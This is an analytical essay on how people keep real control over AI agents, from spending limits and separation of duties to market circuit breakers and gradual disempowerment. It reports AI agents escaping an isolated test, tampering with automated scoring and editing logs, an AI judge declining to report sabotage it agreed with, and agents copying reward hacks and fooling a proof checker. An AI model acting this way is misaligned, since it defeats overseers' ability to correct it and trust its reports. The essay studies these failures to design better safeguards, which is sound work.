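A limit set at the bank binds the ordering agent, but not a person who can log in to the bank and raise it. If the finance director can do that alone, the finance director decides the limit. The warehouse manager controls purchasing through its design only as far as she can change that design and stop others from changing it without her. Formal authority to rewrite the checking program is not enough if only a contractor knows the password, because the contractor can then change the program without asking her and she can't change it without the contractor's help.

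### What each party can alter

Four parties usually share power over an AI agent. The developer trains the model or builds the agent, the deployer puts it into use, the user gives it tasks, and the regulator makes and enforces the law. In the warehouse, the developer is the company that sold the ordering agent and the deployer is the wholesaler. A night-shift worker who asks the agent to order more ice is a user.

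| Party | Limits | Monitors and records | Credentials | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets the defaults and whatever the agent refuses to do | Decides what the agent can report about itself | Can close the wholesaler's account | Can retrain, update or withdraw it |
| Deployer | Sets the spending cap and the list of suppliers | Chooses the reports and runs the checking program | Issues and cancels bank and supplier logins | Can choose another, but seldom alter this one |
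| User | Can change only the settings that the other two expose | Can read what the deployer shows | Can lend the agent a personal login | Cannot alter it |
| Regulator | Can set legal minimums or forbid a use | Can demand records | Can restrict who may have access | Can order tests or a withdrawal |

Who controls changes to the system can vary. A wholesaler that ran a downloadable model on its own computers could keep one version for as long as it liked, but it would have to maintain that version.

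A user's powers depend heavily on the developer's choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that how much an agent does without its user is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. It describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant can pause the agent and send it comments but may be unable to take over or edit its output. If the developer of the ordering agent makes the night-shift worker a consultant, the worker might see a wrong order on the screen and only be able to correct it by asking the agent.

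The regulator has the widest formal powers but usually knows the least about the system, so it often relies on the developer to fill in the details. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover models subject to California and EU law, and expects to update it as its own processes and the legal requirements change.

Outside checks have a similar weakness. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third party issue certificates describing how an agent behaves, but a certificate covers only the version the third party examined. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration,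 so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word about the version it released.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the developer updates the ordering agent, and the agent's bias rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Every order still complies with the 80-crate cap, but the manager's expected loss on salmon triples, and she would now do slightly better to order 50 crates every week without an agent. She didn't make the change and may not know about it. The developer may have used its own control responsibly, to correct a fault that other customers had reported.

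She can recover some control by contract. The developer could agree to give notice of updates and let her keep the old version while she tries the new one on last month's sales figures. That test would reveal a jump in salmon orders before any extra fish was delivered. However, the right to keep the old version is useful only while the developer is willing to keep running it.

A supplier can also lose control of its own product. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, recounts that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so its only available response was to suspend both models for everyone. An American company that used Fable 5 lost access even though the order targeted only foreign nationals.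 Anthropic published its statement on the order three days after launch and announced Fable 5's return on 30 June.

Someone should have the power to withdraw a model, because uninterrupted service for customers would not justify leaving a model in use after its developer discovered that it was dangerous. A deployer that relies on somebody else's model therefore has to plan for losing it at short notice, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the deployer.

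### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

However people divide these powers, the agent must not acquire them. It should not be able to change its own limits, its monitors or the record of what it did. An agent that can raise its own spending cap effectively has no cap. If it can edit the morning report or the record of its orders, it can hide problems from the manager.

An agent can break this condition without trying to escape control. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the program finish by accepting less accurate results, or by dropping the diagnostic that shows something is physically wrong. Either change would complete the task but hide what the scientists most need to know. The agent can reach the diagnostic because repairing a simulation requires access to its settings.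 The remedy is to run the diagnostic separately, under settings the agent cannot edit, even if this makes some repairs slower.

A manager can write "never spend more than £5,000" in the agent's instructions, or have the bank refuse larger payments. The instruction works only if the agent reads it, understands it and gives it enough weight. The bank's limit depends only on the bank's software being sound and the agent being unable to change it. Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover things that no program can reliably check, such as being polite to a struggling supplier. But if a rule exists only in the agent's instructions, the manager shouldn't count it as two safeguards.

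Separation of duties protects against one person or program making a harmful change alone. In many firms, the clerk who orders goods doesn't approve the invoice. DeBardeleben proposes something similar for AI agents. One component drafts a change, and another criticises it with access to the evidence. Sensitive changes need further approval, and the component that carries them out can work only in a restricted area. An auditor later reviews the whole sequence of changes, because an agent's authority can grow through steps that each look reasonable.

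The reviewer has to differ from the agent in its task, its information or the way it was built. Otherwise it may miss the same problems or share the agent's goals. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

These checks partly replace the deterrence that human organisations take for granted. A clerk who thinks about altering the accounts knows that it could end her career. DeBardeleben calls the lack of any equivalent for an AI agent "accountability asymmetry". Engineers can retrain or switch off the agent after an incident, but this doesn't deter it beforehand as the prospect of dismissal deters a clerk.

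DeBardeleben largely accepts that nobody expects personal consequences to deter an autopilot, and that holding its manufacturer liable is enough. But he points out that liability affects the agent's next action only through the controls it has led the company to build, so a fine imposed after the harm helps prevent harm only if the company anticipates it.

### Software that its operator could not read

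The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* had to rely on such controls because she had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't realistically check the code herself. Her agents built a platform for a healthcare practice that helped with note-taking, scheduling and payroll. The researchers interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and checked her account against six months of project records where they could.

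At the start of every session, the main coding agent read a rulebook and lists of unfinished work. After the operator approved its plan, it wrote the code. The code then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that hadn't seen the earlier conversation. The operator tried the code on a private copy of the platform before she decided whether it should go live.

She also decided which lessons from each session went into the rulebook. This mattered as much as her control over releases, because an agent that could add anything to the rulebook would gradually write its own instructions. The rulebook could only instruct the agents, but the system's architecture and file permissions kept them away from live data whether or not they followed the rules.

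She also delegated much of the checking, and the clearest failures occurred there. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks had silently stopped and 76 of the other 80 had passed, the report would have shown 95%, although only 76 of the 100 were known to have passed.

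The most serious incident came from a monitor that could act on its own findings. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. A monitor that can intervene therefore needs limits on its own actions, even when it is out of the agent's reach.

In response, the operator tested the checks themselves by having agents recreate known failures and confirming that the corresponding checks then failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. The researchers also compared her checks with four outside sets of security standards and rules that the project hadn't consulted when building them, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. This shows that her list of concerns was fairly complete, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure.

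The study followed one person and one platform without a comparison, so it can't show that her methods reduced faults. She helped create both the system and its governing rules, which may have made her account too favourable. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, and may have shared its blind spots. The study is better evidence of how checks fail than of how well the arrangement worked. One misleading backup monitor is enough to show that checks can fail, and if the monitors can't be trusted, a month without reported faults proves little.

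### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

OpenAI had far more expertise than the operator of the healthcare platform, but in July 2026 it too relied on safeguards that did not work as its staff believed. The break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, in which the agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to deceive the program that scored them.

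The agents threatened all three things that an agent should be unable to alter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. METR describes joint projects in which agents tried to tamper with the test, including its automated scoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI kept some ability to detect the agents, since a security alert on 19 July led it to uncover their activity.

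The records were more secure. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries made by the agents, though all the ones it saw were small. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that agents edited some of the logs they could reach, but that the transcripts did not come from those logs. The investigators saw no successful change to the authoritative record. If the agents had been able to rewrite it, the rest of the findings would have been hard to trust.

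OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the isolated environment, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about in a shared service the environment depended on. The company's control over the exercise depended on the isolation holding against agents this capable and persistent, and its tests had not established that it would.

By July, some staff had seen evidence against this belief. One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a second alert came on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. When the security team repaired the shared service in early July, the leaders of the response, who had the power to change the design, didn't know that agents had been using the service to communicate. OpenAI resumed the tests, and the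 agents had restored their means of communication by 8 July.

OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible but probably too favorable, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. METR can't confirm the estimate because its investigation didn't cover safeguards. OpenAI also set the dates that METR could investigate and had the right to redact non-public information.

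OpenAI also found that its model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this kind of test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That is a large reduction for measures that don't physically confine the model. But a similar reduction among the 700 agents that joined the attack would still have left about seven, and one agent's discovery can be enough to start a break-in.

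The company has since said it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it later built a central halt system. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Developers would then at least have to write down their belief that the isolation works and the evidence for it. The documentation would be more convincing if someone outside the company also had to accept the evidence.

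### Rules that are too easy or too hard to change

Safety rules only weakly constrain a developer that can change them alone. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. AiNews quotes a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

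Such changes can be reasonable, since a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. But outsiders gain little from a promise that the company can withdraw just when keeping it becomes expensive. The wholesaler has the same problem on a smaller scale. If one manager can raise the salmon cap, the supplier's salesman has to persuade only her, and she may agree easily if she is behind on her quarterly sales target.

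Requiring more people to approve a change makes the system that sets the limits harder to capture, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. For example, suppose each approver independently lets through 10% of harmful changes and 90% of useful ones. Requiring two approvals instead of one would reduce the share of harmful changes that pass from 10% to 1%, but it would also reduce the share of useful changes that pass from 90% to 81%.

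| Approvals needed | Harmful changes that pass | Useful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |

Adding a second approver prevents far more harm than adding a third, who mostly blocks useful changes. If all the approvers rely on the same summary, the extra approvals may prevent hardly any harm.

Laws are harder still to change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed starting with laws that require transparency and adding stricter ones once there is more evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accepts that badly written laws are difficult to undo, but objects that Amodei also expects very powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves little time for a gradual approach. Regulators can act without new laws, but often only after the harm has happened. CyberScoop reports that in August 2026, the month after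 the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena.

A principal can avoid part of this dilemma by making limits easier to tighten than to loosen. In the warehouse, either the manager or the finance director could suspend ordering at once, but raising a cap would need approval from both. If each recognises 90% of real emergencies, and they judge independently, at least one will recognise 99%. But if each also raises a false alarm on 10% of occasions when nothing is wrong, ordering will stop needlessly on 19% of those occasions.

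Limits that are easy to tighten and hard to loosen may also accumulate until the agent can do very little. The wholesaler could let an emergency cut to the salmon cap expire after a month unless the monthly meeting renews it. Automatic expiry is sensible here because the worst result is some wasted fish. But a model that has broken out of its test environment should stay shut down until somebody shows that the isolation now works, however long that takes.

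## Whether control of each agent adds up to control of the whole

A company can set sensible limits for each of its agents and still lose control of what they do together. Suppose an investment firm runs 200 trading agents and lets each one sell up to 1% of a stock's normal daily trading volume. One agent selling its full allowance would hardly move the price. If all 200 did so on the same day, they would be trying to sell twice the normal volume, and the price would probably collapse even though no agent had broken its limit.

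The firm can prevent this by limiting the agents' total sales. If it can safely sell 20% of the normal volume, it could limit each agent to 0.1%. But on a day when only ten agents need to sell, they could sell just 1% between them. A shared allowance would let those ten sell 2% each. The program that manages the allowance needs to check what is left and deduct the sale in a single step. Otherwise, two agents that both see 1% remaining may both sell it.

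Agents may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 200 warehouses buy salmon from one farm, and each warehouse's agent typically orders 10 crates too many or too few. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically off by 10 × √200, or about 141 crates. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error in the total is

10 × √(200 + 200 × 199 × *ρ*).

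With a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to 647 crates. A manager who compared two warehouses' weekly orders for a year could easily miss a correlation this weak. Agents that share a model, a weather forecast or a software update could well be more strongly correlated.

Feedback between agents can create an error that none of them would make alone. If a wholesaler's pricing agent cuts the price of salmon to clear the cold room, sales rise. The ordering agent mistakes this for growing demand and buys more salmon, so the pricing agent cuts the price again. Both agents might pass every test the wholesaler ran on them separately.

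### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The group used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the group had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using methods that also considered price and time.

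High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought the first contracts. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand, so they soon resold them, often to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund group's program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop.

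In a simplified model, such a loop runs out of control when each contract sold leads the program to sell more than one further contract. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands *k* more times within the minute. Each sale then adds 1 + *k* contracts to the volume, so the program sells 0.09(1 + *k*) extra contracts in the next minute. If *k* is 5, it sells 0.54 extra contracts, and the extra selling dies away. If *k* is above about 10, it sells more than one, and the selling keeps accelerating until the program runs out of contracts.

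The price of the E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m. and another 1.7% in about the next 15 seconds. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the program kept selling until about 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter and change their orders. The timing supports this, though one event can't show what the price would have done without the pause.

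The participants had mostly behaved as usual. The fund group's contracts made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling and 1.3% of the day's total, according to a CME reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010). *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders traded as they had on the previous three days. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The seemingly cautious 9% rule allowed the fastest selling when buyers were disappearing, because it set sales as a share of volume, which the programs themselves could raise.

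Safeguards then contributed to a second crisis, in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after large price movements so that staff could check what was wrong. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but when many paused together, sellers had almost nobody to sell to. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' own regulator later agreed to cancel them.

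### Price limits and 24 August 2015

US exchanges have since replaced circuit breakers that acted only after a trade at an extreme price with limits that block such trades. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) explains that the more liquid shares may trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, and most others within 10%. If a share cannot trade within its limits for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

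The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the limits permanent after six years of trials. When a price reached its limit, the episode ended within five seconds more than 90% of the time, and exchanges had to cancel large numbers of trades less often. One study found more pauses and cancellations in less liquid securities, but it covered a period before the exchanges fixed a flaw in how they calculated the limits.

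The limits worked much less well on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. They set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single one. Traders value such a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. But the New York Stock Exchange opens partly by hand on volatile days, and five minutes after the opening it had started trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Traders who couldn't value a fund had good reason to offer a low price or none. That could set off a halt, which removed another price they might have used.

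Many funds halted again after reopening. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds. Trading halted in 90 of them, including 50 that halted more than four times and one that halted 11 times. The paper also compares three funds that tracked the S&P 500. The gap between buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size in two of them, but reached more than 250 times its usual size in the third, between its two halts. This doesn't prove that the halts caused the difference, because poor trading conditions also cause halts. Missing share prices can't have been the only problem, since a large fund of Nasdaq shares was also volatile even though all of those shares opened on time.

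A separate safeguard was designed to stop trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index fell by 7%. The largest fund tracking the index fell by 7.8%, but the published index fell by only 5.2%, so the safeguard didn't operate. The SEC's research note *Equity Market Volatility* explains that the index still used Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares hadn't started trading on the New York exchange. The cautious opening procedure had probably kept the safeguard from operating by leaving the index out of date.

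The exchanges responded with new rules. Since November 2017, trading in a halted share can't resume until its main exchange has held an auction, and the range of acceptable prices gradually widens if the auction takes longer. The rules worked well in the volatile market of February 2018, but by the time of the SEC's order they had not been tested on a morning like 24 August.

This history is fairly good evidence that the designers of a market can control some of what the whole market does. They can interrupt a spiral without knowing which program started it or how any program works, and they have improved their rules after each failure. However, they can't avoid the tradeoff between wide price limits, which let through absurd prices, and narrow ones, which keep the market from finding the right price.

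They also have powers that few other principals have. A share trades on a few exchanges, which can halt its trading everywhere and cancel trades afterwards. The wholesaler has a similar power over payments if all its agents share one limited bank account, but it has no comparable way to stop them from communicating with suppliers or to undo what one agent has learned from another.

### How cheating spreads between AI agents

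Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code that got round the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

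Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, where code that passed the tests was marked as accepted. Of the agents that saw cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

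Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a single cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat.

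Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Agents can learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that all honest work fails.

A rough calculation suggests why a 34% copying rate is too high. If six agents see each cheat and 34% of them copy it, each cheat leads to about two more, and the cheating spreads. If only two agents see it, each cheat leads to 0.68 more on average, and the cheating dies out after about three cases in total. Limiting who can read unreviewed work may therefore protect a team better than making the reviewer more accurate, since 171 out of 172 leaves little room for improvement.

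Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record showed one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the agents used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so one good result doesn't show that a model will avoid copying cheats in other settings.

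The experiments do help answer whether seeing a cheat leads agents to cheat, which real incidents leave open. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* noted that agents probably found the shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. They might have cheated anyway. In most of Vaid's experiments, the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat, so the agents' earlier inclinations can't explain the difference in cheating between those who saw one and those who didn't.

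A company that uses agents to check other agents should therefore consider more than whether each verdict is correct, because a single wrong acceptance can do more harm than many correct rejections can undo. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and asks whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. Keeping reviewers from reading the workers' shared notes would also be sensible, since reviewers might pick up the same habits. If one of the wholesaler's agents learned to record spoiled fish as staff lunches, and was praised in a shared log for its low waste figure, agents at other branches could learn the trick there.

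An honest agent also needs a way to act on what it finds. tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which AI agents were proving mathematical statements. After 37 genuine proofs, one agent's way of fooling the automatic checker spread through a shared library, and the agents cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the false proofs, warned others or complained, but none of them had the means to stop the cheating.

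### Whether a society can delegate away its influence

The exchanges and the researchers could change the rules because they kept authority over the system while it misbehaved. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a whole society could lose that authority through delegations that each make sense, without any AI trying to seize power.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century, and wages pay for much of consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of that output. Governments depend on taxpayers, and on soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this dependence protects us, because we have never seen institutions that could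 do without us.

An employer can reasonably replace its clerks with cheaper AI agents, and may lose customers if it refuses. If nearly all employers do the same, most people lose their wages and strikes lose their force. The government then raises taxes mainly from AI profits, so it has less reason to care whether citizens are educated, productive or content. Elections may continue, but voters lose much of their real authority, partly because politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to find out what the law is.

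Rising prosperity could hide people's loss of control over the economy. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while households' share of spending fell from 70% to 14%, households could buy twice as much as before but would direct only about a seventh of what the economy produces.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when the state corrects the economy, or voters correct the state, the problem can move elsewhere. If the government supports everyone who has lost a wage, people depend more on the government while it depends less on them. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying. As a partial precedent, Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

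Norway shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so it is a much milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues consider.

### Whether owners, voters and the law keep control

Critics can reply that AI agents have owners. The profits go to shareholders, including pension funds, and voters can change the laws that determine what owners may do and how much tax they pay. On this view, people give up control of many particular decisions but keep it at the level that matters, as Chin and colleagues say is possible. The example of retired people seems to support this view. They have no labour to withhold, yet governments hesitate to cut their pensions because they vote.

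This is a serious reply, but pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and many of those workers expect to draw a pension themselves. Someone whose only shares are in a small pension also gets little influence from owning them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares or state payments could keep people comfortable, but doubt that comfortable people would still decide where the economy goes. A shareholder or parliament that can't do without a company's AI systems is in much the same position as the warehouse manager after her clerk has left.

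Another objection is that the argument has too many steps. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence that AI gains authority, that people lose influence, and that they can't realistically get it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* is most convincing about the first step and least convincing about the last, where it gives good reasons why taking power back would be hard but doesn't show that it would be impossible.

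*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped while people were still needed for important work, institutions would keep depending on them. That would limit the damage, though competition would still push employers to delegate everything existing systems could do.

AI might also strengthen the people it serves. A loyal assistant could read a 900-page bill for a voter, or warn a small shareholder that the directors were hiding something. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could still drift even if every AI system followed its instructions faithfully. A voter who learns that she is losing influence can't stop the process alone. Laws exist partly to solve problems that people can't solve alone, and the US exchanges unanimously agreed to tighten their price limits.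 But people agree more readily after a crash everyone has seen than during a slow loss of influence in a growing economy.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's share of output, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These measures would track how far delegation had gone, but both sides expect it to go far and disagree instead about what happens when people try to overrule the arrangement.

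It would be useful to compare governments that get most of their revenue from AI profits with governments that still depend on taxing wages. If both follow their voters' wishes equally well, even when AI companies want something else, the critics are probably right about the state. A similar test for owners is whether shareholders who vote to return some decisions to people get what they voted for, and whether their company survives against competitors that haven't done the same. Repeated failures would support Kulveit and colleagues, and so would finding that no company tried because none could afford to.

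Such evidence may come too late if everyone waits for a crisis. A city that has automated its housing office could gather it sooner by handing the decisions back to officials for a month, while some still remember how to make them.

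## How to tell real control from nominal control

A principal's control over an outcome is real to the extent that, across the circumstances that matter, the outcome would have been different if she had wanted a different one. Any principal can test her control by changing something and watching what follows, as a city does when it hands its housing decisions back to officials for a month.

Good results don't show whether the manager has real control. If she wanted 60 crates of salmon and 60 arrived, she may control the order, or the agent may have been going to buy 60 anyway. She can tell which only by wanting 40 and seeing whether 40 arrive. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains the tracking condition with a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity.

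The test covers only attainable wishes, and it has to include the Friday before a holiday as well as a quiet Tuesday.

To test whether her control is real, a principal can change her instructions, plant a fault or remove the agent, and see whether the results change as they should. These tests are useful because nobody can observe what would have happened if she had wanted something else.

### Changing a goal, stopping the agent and doing without it

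The most direct check is to change a goal. Suppose the manager wants the local cooperative to supply 30% of her cod instead of 10%. If its share rises the next month, the agent may have followed her instruction, or the main supplier may have run short. To find out which, she can pick six of the next twelve weeks at random and apply the higher target only in those. If the cooperative's share is higher in every chosen week than in any of the others, luck is a poor explanation, because there are 924 ways to pick six weeks from twelve and only one of them would produce that result.

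She should pick a goal that goes against the agent's usual tendency. An agent that orders too much will comply with a request for more fish, but that doesn't show it would comply with a request for less.

A stop drill is more informative if the staff don't expect it. An announced drill begins when somebody presses the switch, so it leaves out the slower steps of noticing the trouble and deciding to act. To run an unannounced drill, the finance director could stage a convincing sign of trouble on a Saturday night and time how long the agent keeps ordering. Somebody who knows about the drill has to be ready to call it off. Even ten successes in ten drills are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

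Suspending the agent for a day shows whether people can cope without it. A trial of several weeks can also show what the agent contributes. The wholesaler could take it off a third of its products, chosen at random, and compare their waste and shortages with those of the rest. If the staff just repeat the agent's last orders, the trial won't show whether they could still choose differently.

The manager should also record what happens when she overrules the agent. Suppose it proposes 40 crates, she cuts the order to 25, and the restaurants ask for 30. Her order was 5 crates short, while the agent's would have been 10 over, so she probably improved the result. If she blocks a supplier she suspects of fraud, she may never learn whether she was right. For small decisions, she could toss a coin to decide whether her correction takes effect, then compare the results. If her corrections always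 go through but leave the stock no closer to what she wanted, she influences the agent but doesn't control the outcome.

### What sixty planted errors can show

Suppose the wholesaler plants 60 errors among its real orders and the reviewers, whether people or programs, catch them all. If their true miss rate is *p* and each error is an independent trial, they do this with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

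*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If reviewers catch every planted error, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of errors planted. With 60 planted errors, the bound is about 5%, because reviewers who miss more than that would be unlikely to get a perfect score.

| Errors planted | Errors missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
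| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

If the agent places two bad orders a day, reviewers who miss 5% of them will let through about 36 a year. That may be acceptable for lettuce, but even one miss could be too many if the payment would bankrupt the company. The wholesaler also has to count how many good orders the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything never misses a bad order.

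The bound applies to real errors only if the planted errors resemble them. Suppose 80% of real errors are wrong quantities and 20% are dealings with fraudulent suppliers, but all 60 planted errors are wrong quantities. The reviewers might miss up to 5% of the wrong quantities and all of the dealings with fraudulent suppliers, which the test didn't cover. Their overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%. Planting 60 copies of one mistake also provides much weaker evidence than planting 60 different mistakes.

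Neither the agent nor the reviewer should be able to recognise the test. Reviewers who notice that planted orders always come from an unfamiliar supplier will check those orders and relax about the rest. An agent that detects a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

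Regular tests with planted requests can also reveal that a safeguard has stopped working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier used against chemical and biological misuse. A monthly test might have found such a gap much sooner, if the planted requests had passed through the part that wasn't covered.

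People need to know why a reviewer let an error through before they can fix the cause. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they set out what overseers need. Suppose a reviewer approves an order from a supplier that the wholesaler has banned. Her screen may not have shown the ban, or she may have overlooked it or taken it for an old entry. Or she may have understood the problem but lacked permission to reject the order, or had no other way to get the restaurants their fish. Training could help her notice or interpret the ban, but it wouldn't give her the permission or another supplier.

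### Feeling in control

A driving experiment suggests that people's answers about whether they feel in control can mislead, though asking them is easier than any of these checks. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The car kept a fixed speed of 50 km/h on a two-way country road. The drivers could only steer, and had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles.

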